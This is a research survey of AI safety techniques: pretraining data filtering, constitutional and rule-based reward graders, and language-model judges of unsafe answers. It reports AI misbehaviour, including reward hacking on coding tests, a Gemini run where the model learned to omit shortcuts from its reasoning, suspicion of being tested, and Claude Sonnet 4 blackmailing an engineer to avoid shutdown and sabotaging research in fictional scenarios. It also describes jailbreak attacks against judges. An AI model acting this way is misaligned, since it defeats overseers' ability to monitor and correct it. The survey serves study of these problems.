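This advantage varies a good deal between studies. Rathi and Radford found that reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as reversing a common unlearning method, while reversing the hiding of individual words took 13 times as much.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that anyone with the right dataset could reverse the effects of the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 of computing time. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. This filter worked, and was more effective in larger models, but retraining the largest model on the removed sequences restored its performance for under $80.

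O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that the obstacle will be data rather than computing, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to build. That seems a fair reply where selecting the material takes rare expertise, but it fails for viral proteins, whose sequences are mostly in public databases. *DETER* (2026) explores a different defence, which uses the excluded text during pretraining to make the subject harder to learn later.

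### Useful text removed, dangerous text missed

The weak filter made obvious mistakes. It removed a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. It also removed scientific texts with clear medical uses, including a study of hepatitis B patients and a discussion of how to modify amoxicillin to work against resistant bacteria.

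On the researchers' test set, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Its precision on the real corpus must be much lower, because more than a third of the test set was relevant to biological threats, a far higher share than on the web. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have removed only 0.94% of the main corpus. If those were the truly relevant documents, roughly eight in nine of the 35 million documents that the keyword list removed were harmless.

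General tests barely detect this loss, perhaps because the model is trained on so much other text. It should appear first in sciences close to the filtered topic. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, and even Rathi and Radford's more precise method slightly lowered biology scores. A test with a few hundred biology questions would probably not reveal that a model had become worse at, for example, hepatitis research.

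Filters can also miss documents they should remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the forbidden subject. When the filter missed even a few of the Spanish stories, the model's Spanish improved quickly. Their alternative keeps the flagged text but lets it change only a reserved part of the network, which they delete after training. Unflagged Spanish also tends to change mainly that part, so missed documents do less harm. In a test on Wikipedia's biology articles, the method slowed learning of other subjects by about 6%. The largest model in the study had only 254 million parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a commercial model.

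### Harms that filtering does not reach

A model trained on filtered data can still use the removed information if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. A chatbot with web search could therefore find much of what its developer removed, although the researchers note that the user could too. Adding circuit breaking made the models less able to use the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could take advantage of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a restricted library for trusted scientists only.

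Many harms do not require rare facts. Writing a menacing letter to a neighbour takes only ordinary vocabulary and an idea of what frightens people, and both are everywhere in the corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests can emerge without such documents. This hypothesis fits earlier findings that models trained on less toxic text become worse at recognising toxicity.

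Filtering can also affect how well a model learns to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical words hidden refused about twice as many medical questions as the model trained on unfiltered data, and it didn't refuse more of the other questions. But the model trained on data filtered by whole documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

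### Rewriting instead of removing

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a way to keep most of the unsafe text in altered form. A classifier scores web pages for safety, and a language model with 8 billion parameters rewrites the unsafe ones to explain the risk or add missing context. A page of racist claims might become an explanation of why they are false. The project produced more than 100 billion tokens this way, along with synthetic examples of refusals.

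Rewriting suits harms that a model has to recognise in order to avoid, but it is a poor fit for weapons knowledge because it aims to preserve factual content. A laboratory procedure is still usable with a warning attached. Even falsifying the facts may not help. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite papers on biological threats with deliberate errors, and fine-tuning on the rewritten papers often raised the scores of their models trained on filtered data on dangerous questions. They suspect that the papers taught the models enough biology vocabulary to guess better.

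It also takes more computation. Writing 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about six times as much computation as the whole *Deep Ignorance* filtering pipeline, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter for each token. The benefit also may not last. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

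### What developers say they filter

Companies describe their filters briefly, usually in the system card or technical report that accompanies a model. OpenAI says it reduces personal information in the training data for GPT-5.6 (2026) and uses safety classifiers against harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, the company filters pornographic and violent content and child sexual abuse material "on a case-by-case basis". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's data-cleaning methods. Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data and plan to add detection for individual harms, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

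The documents for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models describe the filtering of weapons knowledge most clearly. OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, with a focus on hazardous biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. None of these descriptions gives an error rate or the share of documents that classifiers removed, so outsiders can't compare the filters with those in the two experiments.

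### The decisions people make

Somebody has to define dangerous knowledge before a classifier can look for it. O'Brien and colleagues adopted WMDP's boundaries instead of setting their own, which is reasonable in an experiment but not for a product that doctors will use. The amoxicillin document shows why these boundaries are hard to set, since knowing how to defeat resistance requires knowing how it works.

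Setting the filter's threshold means deciding how much useful science to give up. Anthropic trained models at several thresholds, plotted their dangerous knowledge against their useful ability, and chose 0.939. Changing the threshold later means training the model again, whereas an operator can adjust a live classifier's threshold in an afternoon. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* were done under a computing contract worth $476,000, and a leading commercial model costs far more to train.

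People also check samples of what the filter removed. Chen and colleagues read some of the flagged documents and found that they matched the material they wanted to exclude, but O'Brien and colleagues' samples included the documents about a basketball tournament and oil prices. As with any classifier, it is harder to find documents that the filter should have removed but didn't. With a pipeline like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, reviewers could start with documents that contain exactly one listed term, since the first stage keeps all of these without running the classifier on them.

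## Training a model against automated graders

Pretraining gives a model knowledge, but it doesn't teach the model which requests to refuse or how to refuse them. Developers do that afterwards, partly by giving the model good answers to imitate and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives a score for each. A training run can go through hundreds of thousands of prompts, so a machine does the scoring:

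1. The model writes one or more answers to a prompt, such as a request for a letter that will frighten a neighbour.
2. A grader compares each answer with written principles.
3. The grader's verdict becomes a number, the reward.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely, and the loop starts again.

Developers trained models against automated graders before they gave those graders written principles to apply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices and then scores the answers of the model being trained. The reward model's standards come from tens of thousands of human choices, which nobody can easily read or summarise.

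### From broad principles to yes-or-no questions

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, replaced human judgements of harm with 16 short principles. In the first phase, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticised each answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. For example, when a prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the first answer recommended an app and the revision advised against it. Another model learned to imitate the revisions.

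In the second phase, that model wrote pairs of answers, and a language model chose the less harmful answer in each pair according to one of the principles. These 182,831 choices, together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained the reward model. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to models trained on human judgements of harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison somewhat favoured it because the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the older human data had probably rewarded evasion.

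A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the grader to decide what harm is. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided OpenAI's requirements into propositions that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each one is true, and the total reward is:

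R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is the probability that one proposition is true, and each w is that proposition's weight, which is negative for unwanted features.

Suppose a user asks for the frightening letter, and the model produces two refusals. In the first, it only apologises and says it can't help. In the second, it also declines and suggests mediation, but calls the user a bully. The second gets a higher helpfulness score because it suggests mediation. All the numbers here are invented.

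| | Plain refusal | Refusal with an insult |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Short apology (weight +0.2) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Statement of inability to comply (weight +1.0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Judgmental language (weight varies) | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Total if the weight on judgmental language is −0.3** | **1.60** | **1.73** |
| **Total if that weight is −1.0** | **1.60** | **1.10** |

Training makes insulting refusals more common with the weaker penalty and rarer with the stronger one. The two answers score equally at a weight of about −0.44.

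Mu and colleagues normally let a program choose the weights. For each prompt they generated four answers of known quality, such as a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer containing the forbidden material. For every pair, the program calculates a loss:

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

The loss is zero only when the better answer leads by at least one point. The program adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The team also tried setting the weights by hand. Multiplying all of these weights by ten raised the share of refusals in the ideal style from 2.9% to 67.5%, so the size of the weights matters in practice too.

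The method needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. In a human evaluation, 97.3% of the resulting model's answers were free of disallowed content, and it answered 97.0% of harmless requests. A model trained on human safety ratings produced no disallowed content but answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. An earlier version of that second model refused every harmless request in the test because its human ratings contained too few examples of bad refusals.

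Models trained with weaker graders were about as safe as those trained with stronger ones, but they refused more harmless requests. The largest grader judged propositions with 93.6% accuracy and the smallest with 43.8%, which is worse than chance.

### Giving the model the policy

A model trained only on rewards has to infer the policy from its scores. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024 and used for its o1 and o3 models, teaches the policy's content directly. A reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge that also has the policy discards the unsafe answers. The model being trained learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt alone, so it has to recall the policy itself, and is then trained further with reinforcement learning. Later versions use a stronger model's reasoning to train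 a weaker one, according to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026).

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what the grader rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that o3 had learned to decide between complying and refusing, and that this made it sensitive to wording. It gave full instructions for igniting a firework compound at a distance when the request resembled an engineering problem, and refused when a blunter request asked for the same details. The newer method scores the answer's safety (s) and helpfulness (h) between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

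r = h × s

Here, a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, whereas in the additive formula a large helpfulness score can outweigh a safety penalty. A refusal can still get a good reward because the helpfulness score also counts safe alternatives and clear explanations.

In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic, the new method made answers safer when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses. Safety was similar on plainly malicious requests. But multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores doesn't protect against a lenient grader. Suppose a refusal with useful alternatives scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.50. A detailed answer that deserves 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety should get only 0.45. If the grader overestimates its safety by 0.1, it gets 0.54, more than the refusal.

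More recent graders also judge one requirement at a time. The grader in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) receives one rubric item with worked examples and must cite evidence from the answer before choosing a level. This makes it easier to trace a bad reward to the rule that produced it.

### How training finds a grader's errors

A grader's error rate is constant on a fixed set of answers, but during training the answers change in response to the grades. If the grader overrates a certain kind of bad answer, the extra reward leads the model to produce it more often.

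Suppose 1% of the model's answers are letters containing a veiled threat that the grader wrongly grades as polite, and it grades every other answer correctly. If each round of training doubles the odds of such a letter, these letters will make up about 91% of the answers after ten rounds. The grader's accuracy will have fallen from 99% to about 9%, even though the grader itself hasn't changed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

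The refusals in the table could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model replaces its insult with a politely worded lecture, and the grader gives only a 0.3 probability that the language is judgmental. Even at the stronger weight, this answer scores 1.70, which is higher than the plain refusal. The model would then learn from the penalty to be condescending in a way that the grader doesn't detect.

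Bai and colleagues saw something similar in 2022. When they trained the model for too long, it became overly harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to most hostile prompts. They reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory answers and by using many principles instead of one. When the grader reasoned step by step, it put nearly all the probability on one answer, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which made the trained model's answers less extreme.

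A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. This is easiest to demonstrate in programming, where a model can sometimes pass the tests without solving the task. *CoT Monitoring* describes how OpenAI researchers caught a leading reasoning model doing this during training by reading the reasoning it wrote before acting.

Models vary in how readily they learn reward hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports consistent reward hacking across a range of open models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The difference may be partly because training can't reinforce an exploit that the model never tries. The problem seems to be shrinking in commercial models. A report covered by Cawley (2026),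 in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

Developers who can catch reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning may be tempted to penalise reasoning that mentions it. Google did this by accident in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the run was small and not part of any production model, so its figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

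Over the training run, language about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

The model could have avoided the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, but it evidently learned to write about them less instead, which made its reasoning less informative to readers. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This supports Google's explanation, though one small run is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models are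 generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which may have made the change easier.

Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The two graders that Yuan and colleagues describe receive only the prompt and the final answer, so they don't penalise the reasoning either. But this precaution doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. In the experiments on open models, researchers added a common penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. The models still learned to cheat, while their reasoning described genuine attempts to solve the problem.

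### Better test scores without better behaviour

Training can also make a test less informative even when the grader is right about every answer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model that sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios. The researchers generated similar scenarios, used a language model to select about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude behaved well, and trained Claude on them. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Filtering the transcripts with a reward model worked even less well.

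The content of the answers made a large difference. The rate fell to about 3% when the researchers used instructions that led Claude to discuss its values as well as behave well, and removed those instructions before training. Expanding this dataset to 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%.

However, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits, in which AI systems probe a model in many other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in situations unlike those in its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

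In a different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so the AI itself has no opportunity to misbehave. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the test score from training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better in an older version of the audit. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

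Most of these experiments trained models to imitate good transcripts because this was quicker to test. The researchers say they have also used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, with similar effects. They do not expect the new data to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encourages it.

### Keeping graders apart from judges

If the same grader model supplies the training rewards and evaluates the finished model, the evaluation will miss exactly the faults that training has amplified. Developers should therefore evaluate the finished model with a different grader model, using different instructions and prompts.

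Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their own work has this problem, because they used the same propositions to train and evaluate their model. To compensate, they used new prompts, converted the probabilities to yes-or-no verdicts, and added human evaluators and two outside checks. Three automated tools measured how often the answers to 790 unsafe requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations were safe.

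| Tool | Helpfulness training only | With rule-based rewards | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's own propositions | 69.3% | 96.0% | 26.7 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 73.7% | 95.9% | 22.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 85.7% | 95.2% | 9.5 |

All three tools scored the trained model at about 95–96%, which gives no sign that it had learned to fool its grader. But the grader's estimate of the improvement is almost three times as large as Llama Guard's. Llama Guard follows a different policy and may have missed some of the untrained model's bad answers. OpenAI's moderation model is not fully independent, because the team also used it to select the prompts and filter training data. The human evaluators also found that rule-based rewards gave the best balance of safety and usefulness, but only by a small margin, with a combined score of 97.1% against 95.8% for the model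 trained only to be helpful.

The results of Alloula and colleagues suggest that even a judge from another company may share the grader's mistakes. Changing the judge also would not have solved the problem with Sonnet 4.5, whose training scenarios were too similar to the test. The test has to use different scenarios from training as well as a different model as judge.

Developers can also undo the separation between training and testing by using test scores to choose which model to release. If a team trains twenty versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and tests each on 500 prompts, the best version will usually appear to fail only about 3% of the time by luck. If the team releases that version and reports its score, the score will be too favourable because the team used the judge to select the model. Kutasov and colleagues recommend trying out fixes until they work on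 a test that is unlike the training data, but each attempt makes that test a little less independent. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* has a section on how early alignment evaluations influenced training. Google's separately run assurance evaluations limit this kind of leakage.

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. OpenAI researchers have published the reasoning of a model that, given a programming task it could not complete honestly, speculated about hidden tests and whether they would catch it. A separate judge would then measure how the model behaves when it expects inspection.

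It is less clear whether training makes models care about pleasing the grader itself. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a way to measure this. They take versions of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning, teach each one what its grader likes and what another authority, such as the user, likes, and then compare whom the versions try to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce their result on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on one model, so it doesn't settle the question for larger models with much more training.

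## Language models as judges of unsafe answers

After training a model, developers send it hundreds or thousands of test prompts and have a judge read the answers. People use the share of answers judged unsafe, such as 2%, to compare models and to decide whether one is ready for release.

### From one answer to a rate

A judge receives the question, the answer and a scoring guide, and returns a verdict, usually with a short reason. This invented guide covers threats.

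| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses, or contains nothing menacing |
| 2 | Rude or harsh, but doesn't suggest harm |
| 3 | Hints at harm in words that could also be innocent |
| 4 | Clearly threatens harm |
| 5 | Clearly threatens harm, with details such as a time or place |

Suppose a user asks for a note that will scare a neighbour into moving his car. The model apologises and says it can't help threaten anyone, then suggests writing: "Please move your car. It would be a shame if someone scratched it." The judge returns a score of 3 and the reason "Refuses at first, but the note hints at damage."

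Whether this answer counts as unsafe depends on the cut-off. If 1,000 answers include 60 with a score of 3 and 40 with a score of 4 or 5, the unsafe rate is 10% with a cut-off of 3 and 4% with a cut-off of 4.

Real guides can be much longer. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, gave their judges 20 safety principles, from physical harm to cultural respect, and described each of the five possible scores for every principle. Two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored every answer on all 20 principles and explained each score in at most 20 words. The researchers averaged the two judges' scores and called an answer unsafe if the average reached 4 on any principle. Other judges only give a yes or no. Some instead pick the safer of two answers, and the result is one model's win rate over another.

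Li and colleagues also had their judges score the reasoning that 15 models wrote before answering. In some cases, a model considered ways to poison someone and then politely refused to help. A judge that saw only the refusal would call it safe and miss the harmful reasoning, which may be visible to users or stored in logs. For all 15 models, the reasoning was more harmful on average than the answers, but by less than 0.03 points on the five-point scale.

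A judge whose guide covers only harm can also give good scores to useless answers. In one experiment, the same team altered a model's internal processing to make it safer. One setting lowered the unsafe rate by 65 percentage points on 20 prompts, but the researchers found repetitive or off-topic text when they read the answers.

### Apologies, order and length

Safe answers often share certain phrases, and a judge may respond to the phrases instead of the content. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this on 11 judges from 2023 and 2024, using 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child abuse material.

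In one test, each judge compared an answer with a copy that began "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" but was otherwise identical. The correct verdict is a tie, because both contain the same harmful material. Nine of the 11 judges clearly favoured the copy with the apology. For GPT-4 Turbo, the copy's share of wins exceeded the original's by 97 percentage points. Command R favoured the original by 49 points. Most judges probably favoured the apology because models usually apologise when they refuse, which makes an apology a good clue to safety in ordinary data.

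The effect is smaller when the two answers differ in content, as they would in a real comparison of models. Adding the apology to all of one model's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 points. Swapping the order of the two answers changed win rates by up to 29 points. Either effect can be larger than the real difference between two models.

The order of the answers still affects the verdicts of some newer judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges, though these were about the general quality of answers, not safety. The small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, with a reliability of 0.992. But when it judged every pair in both orders, it chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within half a percentage point of the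 ideal 50%. A developer who checked only whether verdicts were repeatable would have rated Qwen among the best judges in the study.

An answer's length affects the judge's verdict less than is commonly thought. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, lengthening answers without changing their meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points, and Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict.

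Some judges also give different verdicts between runs, even at settings that should remove randomness. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated the test, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but the changes mostly cancelled out and win rates moved by only about half a point. A single run may therefore be good enough for estimating a rate, but not for deciding what to do about one answer.

Style can still affect judges that read one answer at a time, although the order of answers cannot. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) cites earlier studies, including *Know Thy Judge* (2025), in which small changes in style made judges miss substantially more harmful answers.

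### Answers from models under attack

Schwinn and colleagues' own results are the most worrying evidence against judges. They tried five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. Attacks test whether a hostile user can get around a model's safety training, and these ranged from repeating a harmful request to automated searches for wording that works.

A judge called StrongREJECT screened the answers. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers it flagged as harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437 (22%). Four other judges, all from 2024, then classified a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, they did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The same judge's accuracy could also vary with the model that wrote the answers. When the attack was just the plain request, HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of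 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model.

Moving the threshold would not have helped much, because the scores barely separated harmful answers from harmless ones. Given a harmful and a harmless answer from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge would score the harmful one higher 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

These figures leave out most of the easy cases, so they do not mean that judges are right about only half of all answers. The researchers had people label only the answers StrongREJECT had flagged, because most attacks fail and checking thousands of plain refusals would have used up their budget. If a judge correctly classifies 900 obvious refusals and guesses on 100 confusing answers, its accuracy is 95% overall but 50% on the confusing answers.

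Some of the errors may also come from different definitions of harm. The human labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model at least partly complied, even if the answer included warnings or its instructions would not work. Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges, has its own list of hazards.

Still, the confusing answers matter a great deal in attack testing, because researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts. Suppose a judge has a false positive rate of F and reads N harmless answers to the same request. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

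1 − (1 − F)^N

A judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of wrongly counting at least one of 1,000 failed attempts as a success. One of the methods in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, the judge gave it the highest success rate of any attack, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision for that attack. Another method uses a judge's score to guide its search, so it may find harmless answers that the judge scores as harmful, much as training can exploit a grader's errors.

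Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right, ten independent flags would make it 92% likely that the attack produced at least one harmful answer. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because a judge that misjudges one answer to a request is likely to misjudge similar ones.

### Kinds of harm that judges see differently

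Judges disagree more about some harms than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on answers to 356 prompts. 300 prompts asked for advice or decisions in areas such as credit, visas and hiring, and 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers, and each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about each one. The table shows how much the judges agreed on three of these questions for the English answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters.

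| Question | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Does the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |

Raw agreement on the safety of advice was 74%, but alpha was near zero, which means that the judges agreed no more than chance would predict. Much of the disagreement seems to come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. If five judges called every answer safe and the sixth called every answer unsafe, 10 of the 15 pairs of judges would agree, for a raw agreement of 67%, but alpha would be −0.2. Haiku's verdicts follow a defensible policy, so a clearer guide might resolve more of the disagreement than a better model would.

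Translation also changed verdicts. Alpha for the safety of answers about violence fell from 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu, although errors by Google Translate may have contributed. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash called a Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but called the English original safe even though it lacked them too. The researchers noticed that this judge was better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting omissions. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right when they differed.

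Raw agreement can also mislead because of the items it leaves out. On MT-Bench, a popular set of 2,391 comparisons between answers, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement with people exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for all 21 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51. Chance explains only part of that gap, since a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.70 if two raters would agree half the time by chance. The rest is probably because the raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. On the other two benchmarks in the study, the average gaps were 24 and 10 points.

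### Why some studies find that judges match people

Two studies from 2026 report much more favourable results. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots flatter users, pretend to be human or encourage emotional dependence. Its main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The judges in *Chain of Risk* did slightly better.

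| Study | Answers with human labels | What the judges read | Judges and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues | 6,642 | Answers from attacked models that another judge had flagged | Accuracy near 50% on a balanced subset | 95% raw agreement in a check of 90 labels |
| Huang and colleagues, first test | 90 | Replies to ordinary conversation | Kappa 0.71 | Kappa 0.76 |
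| Huang and colleagues, second test | 180 | The same, with 20 replies for each of nine rules | Kappa 0.65 | Kappa 0.73 |
| Li and colleagues | 80 (reasoning and final answers) | Responses to harmful requests and known attacks | Kappa 0.74 on final answers | Kappa 0.68 on final answers |

Much of the difference comes from the kind of answer being judged. Huang and colleagues took most of their prompts from real conversations or close rewrites of them, so nobody had searched for replies that would confuse a judge. Li and colleagues did include attacks, but took them from public collections rather than generating them through thousands of attempts against one model. Their judges were also newer and had a detailed guide, whereas Schwinn and colleagues mostly tested specialised classifiers from 2024. Newer judges might do better on Schwinn and colleagues' answers, but neither team tested the other's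 judges.

Agreement is lower on contested categories, even in the favourable studies. In Huang and colleagues' second test, Claude agreed with people on 97.5% of verdicts about whether a chatbot had invented personal details, such as having a body or a hobby. On flattery, Claude agreed with people only 70% of the time, although people agreed with each other 90% of the time. Judging flattery requires deciding how much praise the user's message deserves, which is harder than spotting an invented personal detail.

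A judge's reliability also depends on the form of its verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a set of stress tests from the research organisation RAND, found that four judges gave the expected yes-or-no verdict on 61–79% of items in two safety benchmarks. When they graded school essays from 1 to 6, they gave the exact expected score only 37–53% of the time. But an exact match is harder to achieve on a six-point scale, and on essays that a model had written to deserve particular scores, the judges were off by less than half a point on average. Such a judge may be accurate enough to rank answers but not to apply a strict cut-off.

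Finally, the favourable studies are small. With 90 items, the human kappa of 0.76 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.90, so the first test can't show whether Claude is slightly better or slightly worse than a person. Li and colleagues report 1,600 scores, but these come from 80 texts, each scored on 20 principles. Pooling the scores also gives a judge credit for obvious judgements, such as that an answer about poison does not infringe copyright.

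Even a judge that agrees well with people may misestimate how often a model breaks the rules. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the same answers. All three ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.96, but they reported different rates of rule-breaking. Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rules in 28.5% of checks according to Claude Opus 4.6, 29.3% according to Gemini and 41.2% according to GPT-5.4. For the rule against trying to prolong a conversation, GPT-5.4 flagged 79% of answers across all models and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49%.

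Claude had an advantage in the comparison with people, because the researchers had revised their guide until Claude's verdicts matched their own. Claude may also slightly favour Anthropic's models. Its rates were lower than GPT-5.4's for every model, and the difference was 5.6 points larger for Anthropic's models than for others. Most of that extra difference may have another cause, since the two judges differed in similar ways on other companies' well-behaved models. Rates from different judges are therefore not comparable, though a small human-labelled sample can help correct them.

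### Several judges at once

Developers sometimes combine several judges into a jury and take a majority vote, hoping that the judges' mistakes will cancel out. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose three judges partly because two of them had opposite biases about answer order. This jury was much less sensitive to superficial features than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected it. Juries of the largest or smallest models, chosen without regard to their biases, did worse.

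A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Three of the judges classified 51% to 59% of all answers correctly, but only 17% to 30% of the answers that every other judge had misclassified. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would not have fallen on these answers.

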